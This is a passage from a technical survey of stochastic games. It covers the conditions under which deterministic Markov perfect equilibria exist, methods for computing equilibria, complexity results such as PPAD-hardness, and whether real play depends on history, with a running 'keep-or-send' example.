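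- **Transitions ignore actions.** Then nobody can influence the later uᵢ. The guarantee is genuine but modest, because players in such a game can treat each state as a separate one-round game.
- **The discounted sum of uᵢ doesn't depend on player i's policy for some other reason.** The simplest case is a uᵢ that is the same constant in every state, which is a common reward plus a fixed payment.
- **Each player moves only their own part of the state.** *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) uses this condition, with a reward potential that also covers changes in a player's own part of the state. It works if the other players can't react to player i's part. The resulting equilibrium is among policies that use only a player's own part of the state, and a player who could see the rest might still gain.

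*Markov Population Potential Game* (2026) gives a similar condition for traffic, where each traveller is a negligible part of the total. Delays may depend on how many others take a road, but the other travellers must either not affect where a traveller ends up next or affect it in a suitably symmetric way.

*Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) mentions "state-independent transitions" as an easy special case, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) lists them together with separable rewards. Read literally, neither condition is enough to guarantee a deterministic equilibrium. If the heads-or-tails game is changed so that matching always leads to state 0 and differing always leads to state 1, the transitions don't depend on the current state and the rewards depend only on it, but the players are still playing matching pennies. The condition needs to require transitions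 that don't depend on the actions.

Guo and colleagues also complain that few realistic games are provably Markov potential games. This may be because most of the conditions above either prevent players from affecting each other's future or come close to giving everyone the same reward.

### Approximate potentials

A function Ψ can be used to find an approximate equilibrium even if it tracks the players' values imperfectly. Suppose that whenever one player switches policy, the change in Ψ differs from the change in that player's value by at most α, from any starting state. If a joint policy maximises Ψ from every state, no switch can raise Ψ, so no player can gain more than α by switching alone. The joint policy is therefore an approximate equilibrium with ε = α.

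The argument for deterministic policies also carries over. If the players use the deterministic joint policy with the highest Ψ averaged over a random starting state, no player can gain more than α on average by switching, or more than α/μ(s) from a state s with starting probability μ(s).

The approach works well for games that are nearly common-reward. If each player's reward differs from a common reward by at most κ, their value differs from the common-reward value by at most κ/(1 − γ), so α is at most 2κ/(1 − γ). When all players follow a deterministic policy that is optimal for the common reward, no player can gain more than 2κ/(1 − γ) by deviating, from any state. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.01, this bound is 0.2.

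Guo and colleagues proved that every finite stochastic game has such a function with the smallest possible α. The label "α-potential game" is therefore informative only when α is known. In the keep-or-send game, the four switches in the circle change the switchers' values from state 1 by 0.86, 4, 0 and 5. The changes in Ψ around the circle must sum to zero, so 4α is at least 9.86 and α is at least 2.46. The one-step test gives a tighter guarantee without using a potential function. It shows that when player 1 always sends and player 2 always keeps, no player can gain more than 1.14 by deviating.

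For congestion games, in which players share resources such as roads, Guo and colleagues derive a bound on α that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of players. But each player's rewards shrink at the same rate in their model, so the error need not become small relative to those rewards. For other games, they describe the search for α as a linear programme with infinitely many constraints, one for each possible switch. A solution of zero would show that the game has an exact potential.

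Weak acyclicity, a weaker property, also guarantees a deterministic equilibrium. It requires that from every deterministic joint policy, some sequence of strict best responses reaches an equilibrium. Guo and colleagues describe recognising such games as an open problem, though in a small game one can check by listing all the strict best responses.

### Opposed interests, one player at a time

Two players with exactly opposed interests have deterministic optimal policies if only one of them has a choice in each state. Shapley's proof for zero-sum games needs mixed actions only to solve the one-round game at each state. With a single mover, that game is just a list of numbers. Writing v for the values to player 1, the operator becomes

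(Tv)(s) = the largest of r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) over the actions a, if player 1 moves in s,

and the smallest of the same numbers if player 2 moves. T is still a contraction with one fixed point v*. As *Ordered field property for zero-sum stochastic games* (2017) notes, optimal choices in the one-round games at v* combine into optimal policies for the whole game, and here each of those choices can be a single action. Chance may also move in some states, as in the definition in *Universal Complexity Bounds Based on Value Iteration for Stochastic Mean Payoff Games* (2022), since an average over next states doesn't disturb the argument.

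For example, if player 2's rewards in the keep-or-send game are the negative of player 1's, neither player needs to randomise. The fixed point is v*(1) = 4 and v*(2) = 3. Player 1 keeps, because sending is worth only ¾ × 3 = 2.25. Player 2 sends, because keeping would raise player 1's value from 3 to 3 + ¾ × 3 = 5.25.

With the original rewards, the argument fails because one number per state no longer describes both players' interests. The mover picks their own best action, regardless of the other player's value. In state 2, player 2 is indifferent between their two actions, but player 1 must get 16/3 in equilibrium, and neither action gives player 1 that value on its own.

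The result covers somewhat more than zero-sum games. It also applies when the players have equal discount factors and player 2's rewards are a fixed multiple of player 1's. Rescaling player 2's rewards gives a zero-sum game if the multiple is negative and a common-reward game if it is positive. If the multiple is zero, player 2 always receives zero, so every strategy is a best response for player 2.

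If zero-sum players move simultaneously, a deterministic equilibrium exists exactly when the one-round game at v* has a saddle point in every state. A saddle point is a pair of actions where neither player can gain by changing only their own action. This condition is a definite test because v* is unique and easy to compute to any accuracy, although rounding can hide a near tie.

Single-mover zero-sum games also have deterministic optimal policies when rewards are averaged over the long run instead of discounted. *On Zero-Sum Two Person Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (2023) credits this result to Liggett and Lippman and gives another proof.

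### Convex best replies

Firms often choose a quantity or an investment budget from a continuous range. A deterministic equilibrium can then also exist because players can choose an action between two others instead of randomising over them. Escobar (2011), in *Equilibrium Analysis of Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition*, says that a game has convex best replies if, whenever two actions are best for a player, every action between them is best too. This must hold in every state, for all actions of the rivals and all possible continuation values.

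Escobar proved that such a game has a deterministic Markov perfect equilibrium if there are at most countably many states, the action sets are compact, and rewards and transitions vary continuously with the actions. The theorem also allows some jumps in the rewards. The proof maps the players' deterministic policies and state values to both the best actions given those values and the best values achievable against those policies. Convex best replies make the set of results convex, so a theorem related to Kakutani's gives a combination of policies and values that maps to itself, at which every player passes the one-step test.

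The easiest way to verify the condition is to show that a player's reward plus discounted future value is concave in that player's own action. This holds for any discount factor if the reward is concave and the transition probabilities are linear in the action. Otherwise, impatience can help. Suppose the action is a single number, the second derivative of the reward is at most −k, and rewards span a range of R. Let c be the largest possible sum, over next states, of the positive second derivatives of the transition probabilities. The future can then add at most γRc/(1 − γ) to the second derivative, so the total is concave if

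γ ≤ k/(k + Rc).

For example, a firm might earn 0 or 1 a round, depending on demand, and pay x²/2 to invest x, where x is between 0 and 1. If investing raises the probability of high demand by x/20, best replies are convex for every γ. If it raises the probability by x³/20, then k = 1, R = 1.5 and c = 0.3, and the condition holds only if γ is at most 0.69. A much more patient firm may find that investing nothing and investing the maximum are equally good and everything between is worse. This happens if high demand in the next round is worth 10 more to the firm than low demand, after discounting, because the net gain from investing x is then x³/2 − x²/2. Fixed costs can also make best replies non-convex, since a firm may be indifferent between closing for a round and producing a lot.

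Doraszelski and Satterthwaite's *Computable Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics* (2010) ensures that each firm has only one best investment, the simplest kind of convex best reply. In the version that Escobar restates, investing x costs x, and the transition probabilities depend on x only through an increasing, strictly concave function η(x). The firm then maximises −x + Bη(x), where B depends on the rivals and the future. If B is positive, this objective is strictly concave and has one maximum; otherwise, the firm invests nothing.

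The theorem doesn't apply directly to games with a finite list of actions, such as keep-or-send, because there are no actions in between. If the action were instead the probability of sending, best replies would be convex, and the "deterministic" equilibrium would be to choose the probabilities 2/3 and 5/12. Escobar uses this device to prove that mixed equilibria exist. Whether a model has a pure equilibrium can therefore depend on what counts as an action.

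### Private shocks to payoffs

Entry and exit are yes-or-no decisions, so models of industries often use private information to make them deterministic. In each round, each firm privately learns a random addition to its payoff from each action, and its policy depends on the state and on this shock. If the shocks have a continuous distribution, the probability that two actions are equally good is zero, so each firm almost always has a single best action. Escobar's theorem then gives an equilibrium without randomising.

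In the mixed equilibrium of the exit game described earlier, each of the two firms exits with probability 1/11, or 9.1%. Now let each firm's scrap value be uniformly distributed between 4 and 5 instead of fixed at 4.5, with a new independent draw every round that only the firm sees. A firm should exit when its scrap value exceeds the value of staying. If both firms use the cutoff z, each exits with probability x = 5 − z, and a firm's value before it sees its draw is z + x²/2. The cutoff must equal the value of staying:

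z = 9x + 0.9(1 − x)(z + x²/2).

The solution is a cutoff of about 4.89 and an exit probability of 10.6%. If the scrap value varies only between 4.45 and 4.55, the exit probability is 9.2%, already close to that in the mixed equilibrium. The firm's choice looks random to a rival, but in almost every round the firm strictly prefers the action it takes.

Doraszelski and Escobar proved that in almost all finite stochastic games, every Markov perfect equilibrium is the limit of such equilibria as the shocks shrink to zero. The result covers the keep-or-send equilibrium, because a small change in one player's probability breaks the other's indifference by a proportional amount. With tiny private shocks, player 1 would send on about two thirds of visits to state 1, nearly always with a strict preference. This answers a common objection to mixed equilibria, that an indifferent player has no reason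 to randomise in exactly the right proportions. But the policy still looks random to anyone who sees only the public state.

### Which check to try

| Structure | Guarantee | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or weighted potential | A deterministic equilibrium | Value changes, multiplied by the weights, cancel around every circuit of four switches; deterministic policies are enough |
| Reward potential in every state, transitions that ignore actions | A deterministic equilibrium, found state by state | Reward changes cancel around every circuit; P(s′ \| s, a) is the same for all a |
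| Approximate potential with error α | A deterministic joint policy from which no player gains more than α on average | Bound α, then compare it with the gains that the one-step test finds |
| Two-player zero-sum, one mover per state | Deterministic optimal policies | Rewards sum to zero; only one player has a choice in each state |
| Two-player zero-sum, simultaneous moves | A deterministic equilibrium only if every state has a saddle point | Compute v* and inspect the one-round game at each state |
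| Convex best replies | A deterministic equilibrium in continuous actions | Concave rewards with linear transitions, a low enough γ, or a unique best action |
| Private payoff shocks | Each type acts deterministically, but observers see a mixture | Shocks are private, independent and continuously distributed, so ties have probability zero |

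## Computing an equilibrium

The best method depends mainly on whether the game has a last round and how the players' rewards are related. Whichever method is used, the resulting joint policy should be checked with the one-step test, which shows how much any player could still gain.

### Working backwards

In a game with a known last round, set all values after that round to zero. Then, for the last round and each earlier one in turn:

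1. At every state, add the discounted value of the next state to the rewards. This gives a one-round game.
2. Find an equilibrium of each one-round game.
3. Record its action probabilities and its payoffs, which become the state's values for the round before.

If only one player moves in each state, step 2 consists of choosing the mover's largest payoff, so even long games take little time to solve. When players move simultaneously, step 2 requires finding a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game, which can be hard if the players have many actions.

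A discounted game has no last round, but we can cut it off after a fixed number of rounds. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) uses a cutoff of log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) rounds for an error of about ε when values are multiplied by 1 − γ. In the keep-or-send game, unscaled values lie between 0 and 12, so everything after round 25 is worth at most 12 × (¾)²⁵, or about 0.009, at the start. Solving 25 rounds backwards and letting the players do anything afterwards therefore gives an approximate equilibrium from round 1 with ε below 0.01. But its policies depend on the round, so it isn't a Markov perfect equilibrium. If the first-round choices keep changing as the cutoff gets later, backward induction is not approaching a stationary equilibrium.

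### Value iteration

Value iteration repeats the same three steps until the values settle. If they do, the last policies form a stationary equilibrium, at least approximately.

The values always settle in two classes of games. With a common reward, step 2 picks the joint action with the highest payoff. In a two-player zero-sum game, it finds the value of each matrix game, which is a linear programme. In both cases the largest error shrinks at least by the factor γ in each iteration. If the last iteration changed no value by more than η, no player can gain more than 2γη/(1 − γ) by deviating from the last policies. With γ = 0.99, a last change of 0.001 still allows a gain of 0.198. (Zinkevich and colleagues give half this bound, but a player who must choose between an overvalued and an undervalued absorbing state can lose the full amount.)

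With general rewards, the steps can still be carried out, but the values may not converge. In the keep-or-send game, when the values start at zero, the choices repeat every five iterations from the fifth iteration on. Player 1's value from state 1 eventually moves between 5.19 and 6.82, so it does not converge to its equilibrium value of 4. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that no rule for choosing among the one-round equilibria makes the values converge to the equilibrium from this starting point.

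The output is still useful because each iteration adds a round at the beginning of the game, so the policies in reverse order form a plan that players can follow. In this example, the plan is the five-round cyclic equilibrium described earlier. One can find such a cycle by running value iteration for a long time, looking for an earlier set of values that matches the final one, and reversing the policies in between. If the match is exact, the cycle is an exact equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that this works after finitely many iterations in every NoSDE game, provided the method breaks ties in favour of the higher total payoff.

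### Why the right action values are not enough

A better update rule would not solve the problem for a method that derives its policy from action values alone. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that for every NoSDE game there is another with the same states, actions, transitions and equilibrium action values for both players, but a different equilibrium.

A small change to the keep-or-send game shows how this happens. Add 0.25 to two of player 1's rewards and leave everything else alone:

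| | Original game | Altered game |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's reward for sending in state 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Player 1's reward when player 2 keeps in state 2 | 3 | 3.25 |
| Worth to player 1 of keeping or sending in state 1 | 4 or 4 | 4 or 4 |
| Worth to player 1 of player 2 keeping or sending in state 2 | 7 or 3 | 7 or 3 |
| Player 1's value from state 2 | 16/3 | 5 |
| Player 2's equilibrium probability of sending | 5/12 | 1/2 |

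In the altered game, player 2 sends more often, which lowers player 1's value from state 2 by a third. After discounting, this loss of 0.25 cancels the extra reward. Player 2's rewards and action values don't change, and player 1 still sends with probability 2/3. A program given every exact equilibrium action value still can't determine whether player 2 should send with probability 5/12 or 1/2.

The state values contain the missing information, because player 2's probability must give player 1 the correct value from state 2, which is 16/3 in one game and 5 in the other. Zinkevich and colleagues suggested in a footnote that keeping both kinds of values might avoid the problem, but did not pursue the idea. Hansen and Nie later used it for two-player games in which one player moves at a time. They recover the policies from an equilibrium's state values by linear programming, but finding those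 values is the difficult part.

### How often value iteration fails

Zinkevich and colleagues also tested value iteration on random games. Each reward was a whole number between 0 and 99, and γ was 0.75. In each state, a joint action always led to the same next state, which was chosen at random. In the first set of games, two players took turns, and there were 1,000 games for each of the 36 combinations of two to five states and two to ten actions. They ran 1,000 iterations on each game and counted the values as settled if they changed by at most 0.0001 in the last iteration.

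In 99.99% of the games, value iteration entered a cycle of length 100 or less, where a cycle of length 1 is a stationary equilibrium. Of the games whose values did not converge, 48% had no deterministic equilibrium, and such games made up as much as 5% of all games. The rest had one that value iteration missed, so searching for a deterministic equilibrium is still worthwhile when value iteration cycles.

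In the second set, both players chose an action in every state. Stationary equilibria became harder to find as the number of states grew. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions each, none of the eight versions of value iteration settled on a stationary policy. The version that maximises the total payoff found a cyclic correlated equilibrium about 99% of the time. These rates depend on how the games were generated, and real applications rarely have uniformly random rewards and deterministic transitions.

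### Learning rules that reach the mixed equilibrium

In *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2019) tried six learning rules on the keep-or-send game. Each state had its own copy of a no-regret rule, which adjusts the action probabilities so that, in the long run, no single fixed action would have done noticeably better on average. The rules used the action values as rewards, and the program then recalculated those values from the current policies.

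With all six rules, the average action values approached those of the equilibrium. The average policies settled too, but only two rules reached the correct probability of 2/3 for player 1. This is what the impossibility result would lead one to expect. Both successful rules carry information from past rounds that the final action values don't contain:

- **Optimistic multiplicative weights** makes an action exponentially more likely as its past rewards add up, and gives extra weight to the latest reward.
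- **Regret matching++**, which Kash and colleagues introduced, looks at how much better each action would have done than the policy in each past round. It adds up these amounts, ignores rounds in which the action would have done worse, and picks actions in proportion to the totals.

The current policies also settled under these two rules, but kept cycling under the other four. The optimistic rule had to count the latest reward at least four times, rather than twice as in the existing theory for simpler games. Kash and colleagues did not prove convergence for stochastic games, and their players could see each other's current policies. The experiment therefore supports using these rules to compute an equilibrium, but not as a model of players who learn separately.

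### Listing the deterministic joint policies

If n players each have A actions in each of S states, there are Aⁿˢ deterministic joint policies. Two players with three actions and ten states have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If only one player moves in each state, the exponent is S instead of nS, which reduces the number in this example to 59,049.

An exhaustive search solves the linear equations for the values of each deterministic joint policy and applies the one-step test. It finds every deterministic equilibrium, so one can choose the best. If no policy passes, the game has no deterministic equilibrium, as long as rounding errors are smaller than the gains that ruled out each policy.

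With two players, a shorter search lists only player 1's policies, computes player 2's best response to each, and checks whether player 1 can improve. This reduces 3.5 billion tests to 59,049 one-player problems. When player 2 has several best responses, the search has to check all of them.

A similar search can find mixed equilibria in very small games. It involves guessing which actions each player uses in each state, solving the equations that make those actions equally good, and testing the result. The keep-or-send game has only nine possible guesses, but the game with two players, three actions and ten states has 7²⁰, about 80 quadrillion.

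### Gradient steps in potential games

When the game has a potential function, policy gradient methods avoid the search. Start with policies that give every action some probability, and a random starting state that can be any state. Then repeat two steps:

1. For each player, compute the slope of that player's average value with respect to each action probability. As in the existence proof, this is the action value times the expected discounted number of visits to the state.
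2. Move every policy a small distance along its slopes, and project the result back to valid probabilities.

In a potential game, each player's slopes are also the slopes of the potential, so the players' separate steps add up to one uphill step on the potential. If the steps are small enough, the potential keeps rising until no player can gain to first order. By the argument in the existence proof, no player can then gain at all. Leonardos and colleagues proved convergence for Markov potential games. The equilibrium reached depends on the starting policies and may be a poor one.

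A falling potential means the steps are too large or the function isn't a true potential. If the policies keep circling while the one-step gains stay the same size, the game probably has no potential. This happens in the keep-or-send game, where the policies circle the mixed equilibrium. Near it, simultaneous steps of any fixed size push the policies slightly further out.

In potential games, a simpler method is to have one player at a time switch to a strictly better deterministic best response. Each switch raises the potential, so the process stops after finitely many switches. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford proved in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2022) that an approximate version is fast in a class of games where one player moves at a time. In that class, each player receives rewards in only one state, which that player controls, and the rewards there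 all have the same sign. These games always have a deterministic equilibrium.

### Following a path from an easier game

Games without any of these structures call for a homotopy, or path-following, method. It starts from an easy problem with a known solution and gradually changes it into the original game, updating the solution along the way. One common version makes the players imperfect optimisers:

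πᵢ(aᵢ | s) is proportional to exp(λ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ; π)).

At λ = 0, every action is equally likely, whatever the rewards. As λ grows, better actions become more and more likely. If λ grows without limit along the path, any joint policy that the path approaches is a Markov perfect equilibrium. The steps are:

1. Start at λ = 0.
2. Use the slopes of the equations to estimate how the probabilities change a little further along the path.
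3. Correct the estimate with Newton's method until the equations hold again.
4. Repeat until the one-step gains are small enough. If the path bends back, follow it through lower values of λ until it turns again.

In the keep-or-send game, the path leads to the mixed equilibrium:

| λ | Player 1 sends | Player 2 sends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.430 |
| 10 | 0.638 | 0.397 |
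| 100 | 0.664 | 0.414 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 0.417 |

Stopping early still limits how much a player can gain by deviating. If a player has A actions, the one-step gain is at most ln(A)/λ. At λ = 100, the one-step gain here is at most 0.007, and the total gain from any deviation is at most 0.028.

If Newton's corrections fail however short the steps are, two paths may cross there. A sudden jump in the probabilities suggests that the solver has switched to another path, which may loop or lead back. Even without these problems, the path can be very long.

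### How hard the problem is

The main complexity results use a class of problems called PPAD, which is defined using a finite but enormous set of numbered points joined by arrows. Each point has at most one arrow into it and at most one out of it, and one known point has an arrow out but none in. The path from that point must end somewhere, so another endpoint exists. A short program gives the neighbours of any point, but with 100-digit binary numbers there are about 10³⁰ points, and following the path could take impractically long. A problem is in PPAD if it can be translated into finding such an endpoint. A PPAD-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others.

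Deng and colleagues point out that any endpoint other than the known one is a valid solution. Finding the end of the particular path that starts at the known point is PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe to be much harder.

Jin and colleagues compared the difficulty of finding approximate equilibria in four settings:

| | One player moves at a time | Players move simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
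| Fixed last round, policies may depend on the round | Polynomial time | PPAD-complete |
| Discounted, stationary policies | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

With simultaneous moves, the problem is PPAD-hard because it includes matrix games, for which finding a Nash equilibrium is already PPAD-complete. It is harder to show that the problem stays in PPAD with more states and an infinite future. Deng and colleagues published a proof based on a map like the one in the existence proof through Brouwer's theorem. Jin and colleagues could not verify one step of it and gave two proofs of their own, for discount factors not too close to 1 and errors that are not extremely small. Membership in PPAD also makes NP-hardness very unlikely, since an NP-hard problem in PPAD would imply NP = co-NP.

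It is more surprising that computing an equilibrium is hard even when only one player moves at a time. Such games are trivial with a single state and easy with a last round, so the difficulty comes from requiring one policy that works in every round. Jin and colleagues proved hardness for games with many players. Daskalakis and colleagues proved it for two players with γ = ½ and some fixed error that they didn't specify. Their result also covers stationary correlated equilibria, in which a referee coordinates the players, because a referee has nothing to coordinate when only one player moves. In one-round games, linear programming finds correlated equilibria quickly.

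Hansen and Nie gave a simpler proof with an explicit error threshold. Finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for any error below (3 − 2√2)/288, or about 0.0006, even if two players strictly alternate and never have more than two actions. This threshold is for γ = ½, rewards between 0 and 1, and values multiplied by 1 − γ. Without that factor, the threshold is about 0.0012.

The proof turns a logic circuit into a game in which the probability of an action represents a signal. For a NOT gate, player 1 can either take a fixed reward or move to a state where player 1 is rewarded if player 2 picks action 1. Player 1 takes the fixed reward if player 2 rarely picks action 1 and moves on if player 2 usually does, so player 1's signal is the opposite of player 2's. Other gates work similarly. Because the circuit can contain loops, finding an equilibrium means finding signals that are consistent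 with every gate at once. The threshold is small, and the proof does not rule out a fast method for larger errors such as 0.01.

Hansen and Nie also showed that finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game with one mover at a time is in PPAD. If all the numbers in such a game are fractions, it has an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions, as in the keep-or-send game. Lemke's algorithm, which follows a path from corner to corner of a polyhedron, can in principle find such an equilibrium. In October 2025, Hansen and Nie left open whether a version of the algorithm would work well in practice.

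With three players, an exact answer may be impossible to write as fractions. In one of Hansen and Nie's games, three players take turns to pass or stop, with γ = ½. When someone stops, that player gets 1, the previous player gets 466/7 (about 67), the next player loses 680/7 (about 97), and the game is over. The only stationary equilibrium is for everyone to pass with probability

(1612 − 252√2)/1367, or about 0.919.

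With four players, finding an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number. The sum can be so close to the whole number that telling them apart takes many decimal places. The number of places known to be enough grows exponentially with the number of square roots, and nobody has proved that a polynomial number always suffices. For games with three or more players, the practical goal is therefore an approximate equilibrium with a stated error.

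### Deciding whether a deterministic equilibrium exists

For discounted games whose players see the state, this question is in NP, the class of problems for which one can check a proposed solution quickly. One can check whether a deterministic joint policy is an equilibrium by solving linear equations and applying the one-step test. Finding such an equilibrium may still take a long search.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, proved that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is PSPACE-hard, even for two players in a symmetric discounted game without chance. But the players in their games never see the state, each other's actions or their own rewards, so a pure policy is an infinite list of actions fixed in advance rather than a choice for each state. Deng and colleagues cite the result for stochastic games in general without mentioning this condition.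 PSPACE-hardness can't extend to deterministic stationary policies in games with visible states unless NP = PSPACE.

Ummels and Wojtczak (2009), in *Decision Problems for Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, study undiscounted games in which players see the state and move one at a time. Each player wins or loses depending on which states the game visits. It is NP-complete to decide whether such a game has a deterministic stationary equilibrium, from a given starting state, in which every player's probability of winning lies within chosen limits. This result does not show how hard the question is when rewards are discounted and any deterministic equilibrium will do.

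### When there are many equilibria

Doraszelski and Escobar proved that almost all finite stochastic games have finitely many Markov perfect equilibria. "Almost all" means that a game with rewards drawn at random from a continuous distribution has this property with probability 1. The number can still be large. Suppose a game has ten states, the transitions don't depend on the players' actions, and in each state two players receive a reward only if they choose the same side. Each state has three equilibria, and every combination of them is an equilibrium of the whole game, so the game has 3^10 = 59,049 equilibria.

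Finding the best equilibrium can be harder than finding any equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm turn a logical formula into a symmetric one-round game for two players. The game always has an equilibrium in which both players get 0 and, for each way to make the formula true, another in which both get 1. It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether a game has a second equilibrium, or one with a total payoff above a given level. Counting the equilibria is at least as hard as counting the solutions of the formula. A stochastic game with one state has the same stationary equilibria as its one-round game, so these results also apply to Markov perfect equilibria.

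When a game has several equilibria, which one an algorithm returns often depends on factors unrelated to the players' interests. Suppose two hunters each choose stag or hare every round. Hare always yields 8, and stag yields 10 if both choose it and 0 otherwise. The path-following method starts with each player choosing either option with equal probability, so the expected payoff is 5 from stag and 8 from hare. Both players shift towards hare and end there, although each would get 10 if both chose stag.

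Zhang and colleagues' method for games with a fixed last round uses a learning rule chosen according to the equilibrium they want. Under log-linear learning, one randomly chosen player at a time revises their action, and an action whose value is higher by 1 is 1/ε times as likely to be chosen. In potential games, this rule selects policies that maximise the potential as ε goes to zero, but these policies can be bad for everyone, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A second rule selects the deterministic equilibrium with the highest total reward, if one exists and the players' rewards are sufficiently interdependent. Under a third rule, dissatisfied players choose at random and satisfied players mostly repeat their previous choice. This rule selects the joint policy with the highest total reward, whether or not it is an equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, it can select mutual cooperation,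 which fails the one-step test.

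## Whether real play is memoryless

A joint policy can pass the one-step test and still predict behaviour badly. In a Markov perfect equilibrium nobody reacts to the past, so players can't reward or punish each other for earlier actions. People who deal with each other for a long time often do both.

### What a trigger policy adds

In the only stationary equilibrium of the keep-or-send game, which is mixed, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 16/3 starting from state 1. They would get 9 and 6 if player 1 always sent and player 2 always kept, but player 2 could then gain by sending. A trigger policy removes that gain by having player 1 send and player 2 keep until either deviates, after which both switch permanently to the mixed equilibrium.

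We can check this agreement by adding to the state a record of whether anyone has deviated. The policies then depend only on this larger state, so the one-step test applies.

| Has anyone deviated? | Who chooses | Following the agreement | Deviating once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, state 1 | player 1 | send: ¾ × 12 = 9 | keep: 1 + ¾ × 4 = 4 |
| No, state 2 | player 2 | keep: 1 + ¾ × 4 = 4 | send: ¾ × 16/3 = 4 |
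| Yes, either state | the mover | mix: 4 | keep or send: 4 |

No deviation brings a gain, so the trigger policies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. However, player 2 is indifferent in state 2 and would still be indifferent if more patient. Keeping forever is one of player 2's best responses in the mixed equilibrium, so the threatened punishment gives player 2 the same payoff as the agreement.

A harsher punishment fixes this. If player 2 sends, player 1 can keep forever, which leaves player 2 with 0 instead of 4. Player 1 is willing to do this if sending at any point would return both players to the mixed equilibrium, because keeping and sending are then both worth 4 to player 1.

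The players could also change the agreement. Suppose player 1 always sends, and player 2 keeps for two rounds after each arrival in state 2 and then sends. From state 1, this is worth 5.76 to player 1 and 6.31 to player 2. With the mixed equilibrium as the threat, any deviation is worth 4 to the player who makes it, while following the agreement is always worth at least 4.41, so both players now strictly prefer to comply.

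### The folk theorem

Patient players can support many agreements in this way. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved a general result for games with finitely many states in which players see all past actions. As Peski and Wiseman restate the theorem, very patient players can attain, at least approximately, any feasible combination of values that gives each player at least their minmax value, which is the most a player can secure when all the others try to hold that player's value down. Values here are multiplied by 1 − γ. With more than two players, folk theorems usually also need payoffs varied enough that one player can be punished without punishing everyone else.

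The theorem also has a condition on the transitions. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, call a game irreducible if no single player can prevent play from getting from any state to any other. The starting state then hardly matters to patient players, and a stochastic game behaves much like a repeated one. A market whose demand rises and falls regardless of what firms do meets the condition, but a game with a state that play can never leave does not, because one deviation can permanently change what is possible.

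The keep-or-send game isn't irreducible, since player 1 can keep the game in state 1 forever and player 2 can keep it in state 2. However patient both players are, player 2 can secure 1 a round from state 2 but nothing from state 1. So this version of the theorem doesn't cover the game, although the trigger equilibria above exist. To find out whether memory helps in a particular game, it is safer to check a particular agreement, as in the table, than to rely on the theorem alone.

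Fudenberg and Yamamoto extended the result to players who see only a public signal of each other's actions, such as a market price. The signals must be informative enough to distinguish one player's deviations from another's. In their proof, the players follow a Markov policy until the state returns to where it started. They then use the signals seen in between to choose how to continue, so rewards and punishments come only at these returns.

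### The case for ignoring the past

The folk theorem permits almost every outcome and so predicts very little, which is an argument for the Markov restriction. Bhaskar and colleagues say the restriction is usually justified because Markov equilibria are simple, give sharp predictions and highlight the incentives that come from payoffs. Markov equilibria may also describe behaviour well where players don't seem to coordinate on punishments. He and Sun credit Maskin and Tirole with the arguments from conceptual and computational simplicity, and add that in a stationary equilibrium past play affects behaviour only through the current state. In their earlier work on price competition, Maskin and Tirole also thought that Markov price wars, in which a firm cuts its price to win back customers rather than to punish a rival, were closer to real ones.

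Economists who estimate dynamic models have a more practical reason to assume that play is memoryless. They count how often firms in each state enter, invest or leave across many markets, and treat those frequencies as the firms' policies. They then look for costs and profits under which the policies pass the one-step test. This method assumes that firms follow the same policy in any two markets that are in the same state. If firms reacted to history, one of those markets might be cooperating while the other was in a price war, and the average frequencies would not describe the firms' behavior in either market.

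Wrongly assuming Markov play can distort estimates. Suppose an analyst watches the first trigger agreement in the keep-or-send game, where player 1 always sends and player 2 always keeps, and knows every number except player 2's reward for keeping, k. In a Markov equilibrium, player 2 would keep only if 4k is at least ¾(3 + 3k), so the analyst concludes that k is at least 9/7. The true reward is 1, and player 2 keeps because of a threat that never appears in the data. Vespa and Wilson (2017), in *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games*, warn that such assumptions can change both parameter estimates and policy conclusions.

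None of these reasons shows that players would in fact ignore the past. Bhaskar and colleagues come closer by proving that when players move in turn and at most one has unlimited memory, only Markov equilibria survive small private shocks.

The reasoning from the shop example, where entrants saw one period back, applies to any fixed memory length. Suppose player 2 remembers only the last K rounds, and an event in round t no longer affects payoffs. After round t + K, neither player has a reason to react to the event. In round t + K, player 2 still remembers it, but nothing later depends on it, so player 2 has no reason to react then either. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to round t.

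This result depends on bounded memory. If both players of the keep-or-send game can remember a deviation however old it is, the agreement worth 5.76 and 6.31 survives small shocks, because both players strictly prefer to comply and the mixed equilibrium that serves as the threat has a close counterpart in the game with shocks. Bhaskar and colleagues defend the assumption of bounded memory on the grounds that a firm is a succession of managers, who may know little of what happened before their time. In an earlier version, Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2010) reached the same result for equilibria in which at most one player's policy depends on the distant past, even if everyone could remember it.

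The theorem also requires that each new observation reveals only the latest action. In a counterexample, each person in a long line can pay 1, and receives 2 if the next person pays. Everyone sees only the sum of the last two contributions and pays only if it is 2. Someone who doesn't pay lowers the next sum to 1, so the next person refuses too. That person can't tell which contribution is missing. If they think it's the more recent one, paying would bring the next sum only to 1 and earn them nothing, so they strictly prefer to refuse. Cooperation therefore survives small shocks even though each person has only one number to go on.

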